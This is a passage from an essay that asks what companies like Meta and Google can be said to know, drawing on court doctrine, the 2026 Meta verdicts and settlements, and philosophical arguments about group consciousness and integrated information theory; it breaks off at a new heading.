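If the filings are right, the researchers had the information, and whoever stopped the project probably received at least some of it. The company did not report it. The plaintiffs also alleged that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. That statement may have been misleading but not literally false, because a one-week study of Facebook users might not reveal much about teenage girls on Instagram.

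Ending a study also limits what a company can know later. A person who avoids a medical test for fear of a positive result already suspects something, and a company that ends a study may have similar suspicions. But it may also have ended the study for ordinary reasons, such as cost or a bad design, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference.

### How the law decides what a company knows

Judges have long had to decide what companies know, mostly without asking whether companies have minds. American courts usually treat an employee's knowledge as the company's if the employee had it while doing their job, at least partly for the company's benefit, so the knowledge of almost anyone in the firm can count. English courts traditionally required the knowledge to be held by someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind".

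Neither rule works well when no single person knows enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. Federal law required banks to report cash transactions above that amount, and the bank failed to report 31 of these withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury to add up what the employees knew, so that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and two others knew other parts, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction because companies compartmentalize knowledge and could otherwise escape liability by doing so.

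Pooling might work like this at a platform company. An engineer knows that the app sends notifications at midnight. A researcher knows that midnight notifications make teenagers sleep less. A press officer knows that the company has promised not to do anything that disrupts sleep. None of them knows that the company is breaking its promise, but under a pooling rule the company may know it.

The main objection to saying that the company knew is that nobody has drawn the conclusion. List and Pettit's safety panel had a similar problem, since a group can accept every premise of an argument and still not accept what follows. If a person had read two articles but failed to connect them, we would say that they could have known the conclusion, not that they knew it. It seems more natural to say the same of the company unless it has a way to combine the information, such as a review in which the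 engineer and the researcher meet.

Pooling employees' knowledge could also make a company count as dishonest even if each employee was honest. In a 2010 case against Science Applications International Corporation, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected pooled knowledge as proof that a contractor had knowingly made false claims to the government. The lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that even the bank case does not really support pooling, because there was evidence that the bank had deliberately avoided learning the truth. On that reading, the bank's fault was indifference, and its employees' combined knowledge mattered much less.

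The choice of rule also affects what companies try to find out. If only a single employee's knowledge counts, a firm gains by keeping its teams from sharing what they know. Pooling employees' knowledge removes that advantage, but it makes every internal study a potential liability, which gives companies a reason to avoid research on teenagers, for example. The New Mexico judge took a small step to counter this by ordering Meta to maintain its data library for outside researchers and letting university boards decide who may use it.

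Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, wants the law to go further and include software. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis argues that companies will escape liability as algorithms take over decisions from employees, because courts will find no human who knew or intended anything. Diamantis proposes that the law sometimes treat a company as if it knows what is on its servers and intends what its automated systems decide.

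Diamantis borrows from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a mind can extend beyond the brain. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. They claim that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for other people, and that he therefore believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up.

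Suppose Instagram's software estimates that a user who claims to be 15 is 12, and no employee sees the estimate. If Instagram uses the estimate to choose what to show the user, then under Diamantis's approach a court has grounds to say that the company knows the user is probably 12. This matters because American law restricts the data that companies may knowingly collect from children under 13.

The 2022 hearing suggests a limit to this idea. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts it. Data that no team can find without months of work doesn't meet that standard, even if it is on the company's servers, but data that the advertising software uses every second might. A platform company could then know something when it selects an advertisement but not when it answers a court. Similarly, a pianist may be able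 to play a passage but not write it down.

Diamantis's proposal is about whom to hold liable, and a court could adopt it without believing that a company literally has a mind. None of these legal rules depends on whether the company feels anything.

### The verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles

In March 2026, juries in two states decided against Meta within a day of each other. The New Mexico case concerned what the company had told the public about risks to children. The jury found that Meta had *knowingly* broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children*. It counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who used the platform because they were not properly informed of the risks,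 or who would not have used it if they had been. The number of violations therefore does not measure how much Meta knew.

The Los Angeles case concerned a 20-year-old woman, known as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm and awarded her $3 million, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a company can be negligent about a danger it should have known about but didn't.

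The jury also recommended $3 million in punitive damages, which implies more about the companies' state of mind. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for people's safety. When the defendant is a company, it also requires that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrong, approved it or knowingly disregarded the danger. So this part of the verdict depends on what senior people knew or did, and combining what junior staff knew would not be enough.

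In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court decided a second part of the state's case, on whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He found against Meta under both the state's statute, which requires that the defendant acted "knowingly", and the older common law, which does not. He concluded that Meta "knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers, and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment.

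The judge attributed this knowledge to Meta as a whole, without discussing how a company comes to know things. The evidence that Meta designed its platforms to hold attention is strong, since that was an explicit purpose of many features. It is harder to establish that Meta knew the features were harmful, because that requires showing that they were harmful. Meta's expert witnesses testified that existing studies do not definitively show that social media causes mental health problems. The judge thought their analysis too restrictive and preferred an estimate that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they wouldn't have had without social media. But that estimate came partly from survey data and covered all social media, so it can't show how much of the harm Meta caused.

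Meta's lawyers compared its platforms to a polluting factory, which a court may order to clean up its emissions but not to close, and the judge adopted the comparison. It applies equally to a company with no self-knowledge, because smoke harms the neighbours whether or not the factory's owner knows about it. The court could therefore order a remedy for the common-law claim without deciding what Meta's state of mind was.

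In his remedy, Biedscheid ordered Meta to tell users about its risks, including how recommendations can lead people down "rabbit holes", but declined to order any change to the design of its algorithms. He thought the state's requests were vague and would probably conflict with free-speech law and with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. He did order some other changes, such as ending most notifications to teenagers at night and during school hours. But on ranking, Meta could comply by describing the problem accurately to users without changing the algorithm.

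Meta disputes all of this. It said teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The judge in Los Angeles refused in June to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial, and Meta appealed in July. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that YouTube appealed a week later. Meta also promised to appeal in New Mexico. In a statement carried in Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026), it said it had been open about how hard it is to find harmful content and that the claims misrepresented the facts.

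### The settlement with the states

Later in August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to the Associated Press article *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). The states had accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and hiding this from the public. Meta also agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, a pause in notifications during school hours, stronger age checks and limits on "like" counts.

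A settlement ends a case without a court deciding whether the accusations are true, so the $17 billion shouldn't be treated as a confession. Suppose a company's lawyers think it has a 40% chance of losing and that losing would cost $50 billion. The expected loss is 0.4 × $50 billion = $20 billion, so paying $17 billion is a good deal, even before counting legal fees. The arithmetic is the same whether the company's executives knew everything or nothing. The lawyers may fear how a jury will react to an embarrassing email, even if its author was wrong and nobody important read it.

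The new safety features don't prove much about self-knowledge either, because the company may have added them in response to the agreement rather than its researchers' findings. Similarly, a driver who slows down on seeing a police car may or may not have already known the speed limit.

The settlement ended a trial in Oakland after about a week, when Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to testify but Zuckerberg had not. Lawyers lost the chance to ask Zuckerberg under oath which studies he had seen and when. His answers could have shown whether the research had reached the person with the power to act on it.

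### Promises about privacy

New Mexico did not settle its separate case over Cambridge Analytica. In September, a jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about subjects including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. On October 21, Judge Francis Mathew ordered the company to pay $25 billion.

As with the child-safety verdict, the size of the penalty is a poor guide to what the company knew. The jury accepted the state's argument that Facebook had deceived the whole population of New Mexico, and so found about 2.1 million violations on some of the counts. This brought the total to more than 43 million, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Meta's lawyers objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed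 by them. Meta has said it will appeal, and legal experts thought it had strong grounds for a reduction, according to Knauth and Novak Jones's *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (2026).

Mathew's findings are more informative than the total. Hendricks (2026) reported in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the 26 statements were spread over more than 11 years and that Facebook continued to make promises after employees had warned that it could not keep them. For example, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal it promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but it notified the users of only two apps out of thousands.

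At the 2022 hearing, the company's engineers did not know where its data was, but Facebook could still have lied about that data. A person who promises to return a book, knowing that they have no idea where it is, has misled the lender even if the book later turns up. Similarly, the employees who warned that Facebook couldn't keep its promises only needed to know that nobody knew where all the data was.

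Whether this makes the *company* a liar depends on who received the warnings. Many of the 26 statements came from Zuckerberg or from Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer. The judge also quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to change their privacy settings "but obviously don't encourage it". If Zuckerberg and Sandberg knew that a promise was empty when they made it, Ludwig could say that "Facebook lied" is shorthand for a fact about two people. If a warning stopped with a manager several levels below them, nobody who made the promise was lying. The company then lied only if the manager's knowledge can be combined with the executive's words, and the court in Washington refused to find dishonesty by adding up what different employees knew.

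## Philosophical arguments about conscious groups

A court can decide what Meta knew without asking whether Meta feels anything. Philosophers have asked whether a group could have feelings of its own, though their example is usually a country.

### The population of China as a brain

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism*, first published in 1978. Block imagined that the government of China persuades a billion people to do the work of one human brain for an hour. A two-way radio links each person to certain other people and to an artificial body. Satellites display letters that everyone in the country can see. Each person follows a simple rule, such as pressing a button when a particular letter is showing and a particular signal arrives.

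Suppose the artificial body steps on a nail. Signals pass among the people, and the body jumps back, says "ouch" and looks for a bandage. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes such behaviour. The billion people together are in a state that plays this role, so functionalism implies that the system is in pain, even if everyone in it is comfortable. Block found this absurd. In *Functionalism and qualia*, Speaks (2006) explains that Block accuses functionalism of "liberalism", or attributing minds to things that don't have them.

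The people of China could never actually simulate a human mind for an hour. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* points out that there are too few of them, and that they would work too slowly and get bored. But the thought experiment only has to be coherent, not practical. If such a system could do everything a person does and still feel nothing, then almost every version of functionalism is false. A functionalist can reply that the system would feel pain, or add a rule that nothing with a mind can have parts with minds of their own.

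If Block is right, evidence about how Google is organised could never be enough to show that Google feels anything. Even if he is wrong, Google is very unlike the billion people in his thought experiment, who copy a human brain in detail. Google's staff write software and go to meetings, and nobody has arranged their work to reproduce the causes and effects of pain.

### From rabbits to the United States

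Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that a real country might be conscious without any special radios. The argument starts from materialism, the view that everything, including the mind, consists of material stuff. It goes roughly like this:

1. If materialism is true, people are conscious because their matter is organised in the right way.
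2. Rabbits are conscious too, so consciousness doesn't require language or human intelligence.
3. Aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious, even if their bodies worked very differently from ours.
4. Some of these aliens could have bodies in separate pieces, or small animals in place of brain cells, so neither feature rules out consciousness.
5. A scattered creature with only a rabbit's intelligence could therefore be conscious as well.
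6. The United States is a scattered thing with people as parts, and it has the features that materialists usually give as the reason why brains are conscious.
7. So if materialism is true, the United States probably has experiences of its own, in addition to those of its residents.

Schwitzgebel supports the fourth step with two invented species. A "Sirian supersquid" has a thousand tentacles, which contain most of its brain. The tentacles signal to one another with light, so they can detach and hunt far apart while the animal goes on thinking as one. Supersquids write philosophy and describe their dreams. An "Antarean anthead" looks like a woolly mammoth, but its head and hump contain ten million tiny insects instead of neurons. Antheads think ten times more slowly than people do, but they hold jobs, marry and love Shakespeare, though no single insect knows anything about him. Schwitzgebel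 thinks that anyone who got to know these species would consider them conscious, and that denying their consciousness because of the gaps between their parts would be mere prejudice.

The case for the sixth step begins with the quantity of information that people exchange. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or about 10¹⁴ in total. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, but a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells, and much of what people see is the work of other people. If one three-hundredth of the stimulation of these cells counts as communication, the total is 3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ / 300 = 10¹⁴, the same as the number of connections in the brain. Schwitzgebel accepts that quantity isn't enough, since a huge download presumably feels nothing. But the country also uses information to pursue goals, as when it invaded Iraq or watches for asteroids,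 and to describe itself, as when it counts its residents or announces its position on foreign affairs.

The hardest step to accept is from a scattered creature with a rabbit's intelligence to a country. We have good reason to think another creature is conscious if it has a brain much like ours, as a rabbit does, or if it can describe its experiences, as a supersquid does when it tells us about its dreams. The "squidbit", a relative of the supersquid with a rabbit's intelligence, meets neither condition. Schwitzgebel answers that supersquids can reason from the squidbit's likeness to them, just as we reason from the rabbit's likeness to us. But the United States has no relative that can describe its experiences. It publishes facts about itself, such as its unemployment rate, but neither it nor any other country has ever described an experience of its own. A defender of the argument must therefore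 say that moderately clever behaviour is enough by itself. Some materialists will agree, but the rabbit example doesn't establish it.

### Running the argument backwards

Schwitzgebel does not claim to know that materialism is true. Someone who is certain that the United States has no experiences can treat the argument as a reason to doubt materialism or one of the judgements about rabbits and aliens. In the later book version, Schwitzgebel lists four possible reactions: accept the conclusion, reject materialism, look for a better account of consciousness that excludes countries, or give up theorising about such things. Schwitzgebel dislikes only the last and does not choose among the other three.

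In *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers*, Schwitzgebel (2014) reports that about half of the prominent materialist philosophers who replied to his emails about the conclusion did not rule it out. Surveys of the public have also given more mixed results than he expected.

Materialists who want to exclude countries can tighten the requirements for consciousness, but they may then also exclude beings that seem conscious. If consciousness requires language, then dogs and babies aren't conscious, and the United States might still qualify, because it issues threats and promises. If it requires neurons in a single brain, then the hypothetical supersquids and antheads aren't conscious, however well they talk. Block and John Searle say only that consciousness requires something like human biology, and Searle allows that quite different mechanisms might also produce it.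 Schwitzgebel replies that the only well-developed accounts of what makes brains special mention features that the United States also has. This reply isn't decisive, because people may not have developed the right account yet.

### Google in place of the United States

Schwitzgebel asks in the 2014 paper whether Exxon-Mobil is conscious if the United States is, and asks the same about Google in the book. Both questions are left open, so applying the argument to a platform company goes beyond Schwitzgebel's claims. The argument's first five steps don't mention countries, so they need no changes. The sixth depends on how well a company meets the same criteria.

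A company has far fewer people than a country, so it scores much lower on Schwitzgebel's measure of information exchange. Schwitzgebel gives the first two totals below and the figure of under 10⁸ neurons for a mouse. The other totals use the same method, and the mouse total assumes that mouse neurons have as many connections as human neurons.

| System | Calculation | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 | 10¹⁴ |
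| United States | 3 × 10⁸ people × 10⁸ cells / 300 | 10¹⁴ |
| Mouse brain | 10⁸ neurons × 1,000 | 10¹¹ |
| Company with 100,000 staff | 10⁵ people × 10⁸ cells / 300 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Stadium crowd of 60,000 | 6 × 10⁴ people × 10⁸ cells / 300 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |

The company's total is about a third of the mouse's, which might be enough for consciousness if mice are conscious. But a football crowd's total is more than half of the company's, so the measure isn't very informative. It also leaves out software, which moves a great deal of information around a platform company. Schwitzgebel leaves open whether computers are part of the United States or part of its surroundings. Google's ranking system is clearly part of Google, so the case for counting what computers do as the group's own activity is stronger for a company than for a country.

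A platform company is also good at responding to events in pursuit of a goal. When people posted less on Facebook, the company changed its ranking system, tested the effects on users and adjusted the system again. A country rarely has a single measure of success that so many of its parts work towards. Companies are less good at weighing harms, but countries also do this inconsistently.

A company is less self-sustaining than a country. Schwitzgebel answers the objection that a country isn't an organism by arguing that the United States feeds, heals, educates and defends its own parts, and that countries even reproduce by splitting, as Britain did when it lost its American colonies. Google's staff buy their food elsewhere, see outside doctors and rely on the army of the country they live in. Schwitzgebel doubts that any of this matters for consciousness, since a brain in a vat might be conscious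 without being able to feed itself.

The third criterion is self-description. The 2012 draft of *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* mentions the country's "self-reports and self-critiques". Meta produces both. It publishes accounts and figures on rule-breaking, and its engineers wrote the document that compared its user data to ink in a lake. A country does more of its self-criticism in public, through courts, elections and newspapers, and its critics sometimes take over the government, whereas Meta's researchers could seldom change the products they criticised. But neither the company nor the country describes any experiences, and such descriptions are what make the supersquids so convincing.

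### Who does the thinking?

The philosopher Fred Dretske objected to Schwitzgebel that a country's representations depend on the conscious states of other beings, just as a column of mercury represents the temperature only because people use it as a thermometer. Dretske thought that a conscious thing must have "natural" representations, which don't get their meaning from others in this way.

Schwitzgebel replies that people use a thermometer from outside, whereas residents are parts of their country. He adds that the insects in an anthead are also parts of it, and that most materialists should allow that the anthead is conscious. The reply works less well for a company such as Google. Its staff are parts of it, but outside lawmakers and investors help determine what its accounts must represent. A ranking system's estimate that someone likes cycling, however, comes from that person's behaviour,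 without anyone having to attach the meaning by hand. Engineers still chose what the system should estimate, so it is hard to say whether Dretske would have considered the estimate a natural representation.

David Chalmers suggested a different objection, without endorsing it. A country's clever behaviour may come almost entirely from the cleverness of its people, and hardly at all from the connections between them. If an anthead's hump contained two small people instead of ten million insects, and they ran the animal by talking to each other, it would act intelligently, but we would probably say that the only minds in it were theirs.

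Schwitzgebel answers that the parts of a conscious animal may also do most of the information processing. A rabbit's visual system may detect a snake largely by itself and then pass the result to the rest of the rabbit, which is presumably still conscious of the snake. He adds that the two people in the hump exchange very little information compared with 300 million residents.

The experiments that platform companies run on users offer a better answer to Chalmers. They often show that the companies' staff were wrong, and the organisation of the tests matters at least as much as anyone's cleverness. But a fairly simple program could run the same kind of test, so being able to run them is poor evidence of feeling.

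Daniel Dennett made a more practical objection, that countries differ so much from people in their behaviour and organisation that calling them conscious is unhelpful, because it invites us to imagine something too much like ourselves. Schwitzgebel agrees that we should be careful, since the United States can't feel blood rush to its head when it is angry, and he declines to guess what enforcing an embargo feels like. This caution makes the claim safer but less useful, because a regulator who learned that Google had experiences, but not whether a break-up would feel good or bad to it, would not know what to do differently.

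### Conscious wholes with conscious parts

Someone might accept that a supersquid is conscious but still think that a country can't be, because the country's parts are already conscious. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam stipulated that nothing that feels pain can have parts that feel pain, mainly to rule out a swarm of bees feeling pain as a single being. Giulio Tononi, one of the developers of phi, has a rule with a similar effect: when one integrated system contains another, only the one that integrates the most information is conscious.

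Both rules have strange consequences. Block pointed out that if tiny conscious creatures got into your brain and took over the work of some neurons, Putnam's rule implies that you would become unconscious, even if you kept talking exactly as before. Schwitzgebel adds that under Tononi's rule, a certain kind of election or social networking app could make everyone lose consciousness.

Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposed a narrower rule to avoid such results. A whole is not conscious if both of these conditions hold:

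- At least one of its parts has a role that requires conscious thoughts about the whole, such as what it is or what it should do.
- If no part played such a role, the whole would lose the features that would otherwise make it conscious.

The rule gives sensible results in several cases. A car with a driver moves intelligently only because the driver thinks about where the car should go, so the car and driver do not form an additional mind. An anthead can still be conscious if its insects know nothing about it. Meta seems to be more like the car. Its managers think about what Meta should do, and its lawyers about what Meta has promised. If nobody did this, the company would soon lose most of what makes it look like an agent.

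In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) calls this the best defence of such a rule so far, but has three concerns about it.

First, the rule leaves room for other conscious groups, perhaps even the United States. Schwitzgebel uses "the United States" to mean roughly the people and their artifacts, such as computers, but not the land. When most people think about the United States, they may have the government or the territory in mind, in which case they aren't thinking about the thing that is supposed to be conscious. This argument is less likely to work for a company such as Meta, whose managers probably do think about something close to its staff, rules and software, since those are what they manage.

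The second concern is that a group's consciousness would depend on its members' moods. Schwitzgebel imagines Leo, who handles video from part of an ocean trench for a conscious group.

| Day | What happens to Leo | Is the group conscious of the trench? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | He knows nothing about the group and does his job | Yes |
| Tuesday | He learns about the group but would do the job anyway | Yes |
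| Wednesday | He is depressed, and carries on only because the group needs him | No |
| Thursday | He feels better and no longer needs that reason | Yes |

The video is the same every day, and so is everything the group does and says about the trench. Yet its experience of the trench disappears on Wednesday and returns on Thursday.

Kammerer could avoid this by saying that a role *requires* conscious thoughts only if nothing could fill it without them. But on Kammerer's own theory, unconscious things can do very complicated jobs, so the rule might then never exclude anything. This stricter reading also has an odd consequence for companies that automate. If unconscious software can do a manager's job, then the job never required conscious thoughts about the company, and the rule gives us no reason to deny that the company is conscious. This still wouldn't be evidence that the company feels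 anything.

The third concern is that the rule may lack independent support. Kammerer argues that we shouldn't attribute consciousness to a thing if the mental states of others already explain its behaviour, because we should prefer the simpler explanation. Schwitzgebel replies that cells can in principle explain what a person does, so a general principle would also count against attributing consciousness to humans. If the principle applies only to groups, it looks designed to give the desired answer. Besides, the group explanation is often the simpler one. For example, an army landed where it did because that gave it the clearest path to the capital, and a list of every soldier's motives would be much longer.

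Kammerer's idea seems stronger as advice about evidence than as a law about which things are conscious. If the thoughts of Meta's staff, together with its software, explain everything Meta does, its behaviour gives us little reason to believe in an additional stream of experience, although there might still be one. Leo's mood is no problem for this version, because it affects how we explain the group's behaviour but not what the group feels. The comparison with cells is no problem for it either. People have access to their own experiences, which nobody has to a company's, and they don't infer from their behaviour that they are conscious. Explaining that behaviour in terms of cells therefore gives them no reason to doubt that they are.

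### Pettit's milder account

Pettit (2018) defends a less radical kind of group consciousness in "Consciousness Incorporated". In "Flavors of Group Consciousness", Schwitzgebel (2019) tries to work out how much less radical it is.

Everyone accepts "vanilla" group consciousness. A theatre audience feels alarm when an actor collapses, but only in the sense that most of the people in it do. "Chunky Monkey with Extra Nuts" is the other extreme, in which the group has a stream of experience in addition to its members' streams. If a company with 100,000 employees were conscious in this way, there would be 100,001 streams, and the extra one might be unlike anything an employee has ever felt.

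Pettit takes an intermediate position. In one of his examples, which works like List's case of the safety device, a group adopts three claims together although no member believes all three. Pettit calls the relevant kind of consciousness "coawareness" and appears to equate it with access consciousness. In his view, the group is no more separate from its suitably organised members than a statue is from its molecules.

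Schwitzgebel asks what makes the group's belief conscious. One possible answer is that individual members consciously think "we believe this". In that case, only individuals have experiences, and Pettit has added a rule for deciding which of those experiences count as the group's. This is close to the ordinary view. The other answer is that the connections between members produce an experience that none of them has, which is the radical view that Pettit presumably wants to avoid. It is unclear from Pettit's text which answer he accepts. According to Schwitzgebel, Pettit holds that, at least for beliefs, access consciousness implies that there is something it is like to have them, but he also claims to be setting phenomenal consciousness aside.

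In the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Luke Roelofs defends a position closer to the radical one. Roelofs thinks a group could have a real experience made up of its members' experiences, related to one another in certain ways. Nobody would notice this, because each member is aware of only one piece and the group can't make out the fine detail. Roelofs expects the experiences of any real conscious group to be less human in structure than those of Block's billion people, but thinks they might be closer in content to what the group's members feel. If this applied to Facebook, a company-wide worry about falling engagement would consist of many employees' worries and probably be about much the same thing.

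List agrees with Pettit that companies have beliefs, but *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2018) uses integrated information theory to argue that they have no experiences. *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis* (Overgaard and Salice, 2019) challenges the idea that a group can have beliefs of its own without any experience of its own. It starts from the claim that a state is a belief only if its owner is disposed to access it. If the challenge succeeds, Google either has experiences or does not literally believe that chatbots threaten its search business. A functionalist could reply that Google has the required access if the people and software that set its budgets can use that forecast about chatbots, whether or not the company feels anything.

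## What theories of consciousness imply for companies

The arguments about supersquids and antheads depend on judgements about imaginary creatures. Scientific theories of consciousness are based instead on studies of people, such as comparisons of the brain in waking and in deep sleep. Several state their conditions for consciousness generally enough for us to ask whether a company meets them.

List uses the term "bridge principle" for a condition that links how a system works to whether it has experiences. List has no doubt that companies can be aware of things in the functional sense. List's own university even has a state somewhat like sleep, when its offices close for the holidays, its email servers send automatic replies, and only an emergency such as a press scandal rouses it. Whether the university has experiences depends on which bridge principle is true, and scientists have not agreed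 on one.

### Integrated information and exclusion

Proponents of integrated information theory start with features they think every experience has, then work out what kind of physical system could account for them. One feature is unity. Tononi and Koch (2015) point out that seeing the word HONEYMOON is not the same as seeing HONEY on the left plus MOON on the right. Proponents infer that the physical basis of an experience must also be unified, so that cutting it in two would change how it works. Phi is a measure of the size of that change.

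Experience is also definite. A person looking at a bedroom sees that bedroom, and doesn't have a second, simultaneous experience of the same scene without its colours. This is the basis of the exclusion postulate, Tononi's rule that only the system with the highest phi is conscious when several overlap. (Recent versions pick the winner with one quantity and measure how much consciousness it has with another, as *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) explains.)

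A conversation links two people, so the pair has some phi, but much less than either person's brain, whose neurons are highly integrated. Tononi and Koch conclude that each person has an experience but the pair has none of its own. They also conclude that the 300 million people of the United States have no collective experience, and the same reasoning applies to Google's staff.

They also describe the reverse case, in which a future device connects two brains so closely that the pair has a higher phi than either brain alone. Both people would then lose their individual minds, and a single new mind would replace them. The theory therefore implies that if Google as a whole became conscious, its employees would stop being conscious. So even without calculating phi, we can treat an engineer who is awake at her desk as evidence that Google, with her as a part, has no experience.

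The parts of Google outside anyone's brain are mostly computers. Tononi and Koch suspect that a digital computer breaks up into many tiny systems with very little phi each, because its components have few connections between them. A network that passes signals only forwards, from input to output, has a phi of zero, however useful its output. *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test* (Koch, 2018) describes the underlying idea that intelligence concerns what a system does, while consciousness concerns what it is. On this theory, AI could make Google far more capable without making it any more conscious.

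The exclusion postulate is open to doubt. Tononi and Koch defend it as simpler, because counting overlapping systems separately would count the same causes more than once. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, consider it a reasonable assumption but admit that it isn't obvious from introspection. Roelofs (2019), in *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, argues that conscious ants would not prevent their colony from being conscious. Engel and Malone also raise the possibility of a theory in which conscious people can belong to conscious groups.

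### Why List expects companies to have low phi

List also argues, without relying on exclusion, that a company's phi is low. The argument uses a simplified version of phi, which is calculated by dividing a system into two parts, A and B. With A's state fixed and B's state chosen at random, one measures how uncertain A's next state becomes, then repeats this with A and B swapped and adds the two results. Phi is the total for the division at which the parts depend on each other least, allowing for their size.

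A hypothetical company has two divisions of 100 people, each of whom answers yes or no every day. Most people copy yesterday's answer from a colleague in their own division, but three people in each division copy three different people in the other. Randomising one division's answers makes three answers in the other unpredictable, which is three bits of uncertainty. The total for both directions is six bits, so the phi of the whole company can't exceed six, however busy each division is. If all 200 people copied a different person in the other division, splitting the company between the divisions would give 200 bits.

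List gives three reasons to think that real companies resemble the first case:

- They consist of fairly self-contained units, which depend more on what happens inside them than on one another.
- Even within the board of directors, replacing some members with random votes would leave the others working in a fairly orderly way.
- Most of the information processing happens inside people's heads, as Chalmers suggested about countries.

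List concludes that a company's phi is above zero but far below that of a rat or a mouse. This is a judgement about how companies work, and List doesn't calculate phi for any company.

Weak or one-way links between a company's parts seem to be the best reason to expect its integrated information, or phi, to be low. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), phi is highly sensitive to "fault lines" between parts that interact weakly or in only one direction, so a single weak link can keep the phi of a whole company low. Platform companies appear to have many, such as the separate testing spaces for different parts of Google's search. By comparison, about 200 million fibres connect the two halves of a human brain.

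List's argument assumes only that a high phi is necessary for rich experience, not that it is sufficient. The full theory implies that some very simple things are conscious. According to Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepts that a large flat grid of simple logic gates is conscious. Someone who finds this absurd can still accept List's conclusion about companies.

### Kramer's reply

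*What it might be like to be a group agent* (Kramer, 2021) argues that groups could in principle be integrated enough to have significant experience. Kramer thinks List's reasons for doubting this fit some groups and not others. In doubles tennis, for example, replacing one player with a random process would force the other to cover the whole court. Long-term partners often remember different things and rely on each other for the rest. In a good brainstorming session, the useful ideas may come from links between what different people say.

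The case is harder to make for large companies, and Kramer concedes that what human resources is doing doesn't much affect a public relations department. But when the company acts as a whole, it combines information from sales, accounting, manufacturing and other departments. Kramer compares this to vision, in which some circuits detect lines mostly on their own and the brain later combines their results with others.

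The tennis example shows that members of a group can depend heavily on one another, but not that they do so nearly as much as the parts of a brain. Kramer also counts mainly the information that matters to the group's task, whereas phi includes every cause and effect within the system. If we counted only information relevant to the task, almost any team would look highly integrated.

On exclusion, Kramer replies that two people can each have a definite experience of the same scene, so a group could have a definite experience as well. This seems right, because we can't infer how many experiences one brain can contribute to from the fact that each experience has boundaries. Kramer's evidence that groups have a perspective of their own is less convincing. In Kramer's example, a group is aware of the most common age among its members, although each member knows only their own age. But if nobody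 has compared the ages, the information is only scattered around the group, as it was among the bank employees whose knowledge a court once added together.

Kramer's conscious groups would also differ from people because they would probably have experiences only while working on a shared task. A company would therefore be in "zombie-mode" outside working hours.

### What someone would have to measure

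Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has computed phi for any real physical system, and that the theory doesn't define it well enough for one. Researchers have computed only proxies, such as the group phi that Engel and Malone calculated from records of who was active. To decide between List and Kramer properly, researchers would need to:

1. Choose the elements of the company, which could be neurons, transistors, people or teams. The theory requires whichever choice gives the highest value, so they would have to try them all.
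2. Choose a time step in the same way, from milliseconds to months.
3. Find out what the company would do next from every possible state, including states that never occur. For just 100 people who can each say yes or no, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, states.
4. Test every way of dividing the company into parts.
5. Repeat all this for every overlapping system, including each employee's brain, if they accept exclusion.

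This is hopeless in practice, but a cruder test might be possible. In brain experiments, researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the cortex and record the response. In conscious people the response is varied and spreads widely, while in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays local or becomes repetitive. A company could give one team an unexpected piece of news and trace its effects on everyone else's decisions. The result might show which of two companies is more integrated, but not whether either is more integrated than a mouse, because the measurements would have different units. Barrett and colleagues add that the brain results fit weaker versions of the theory equally well, and arguably other theories too.

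### Does a company have a global workspace?

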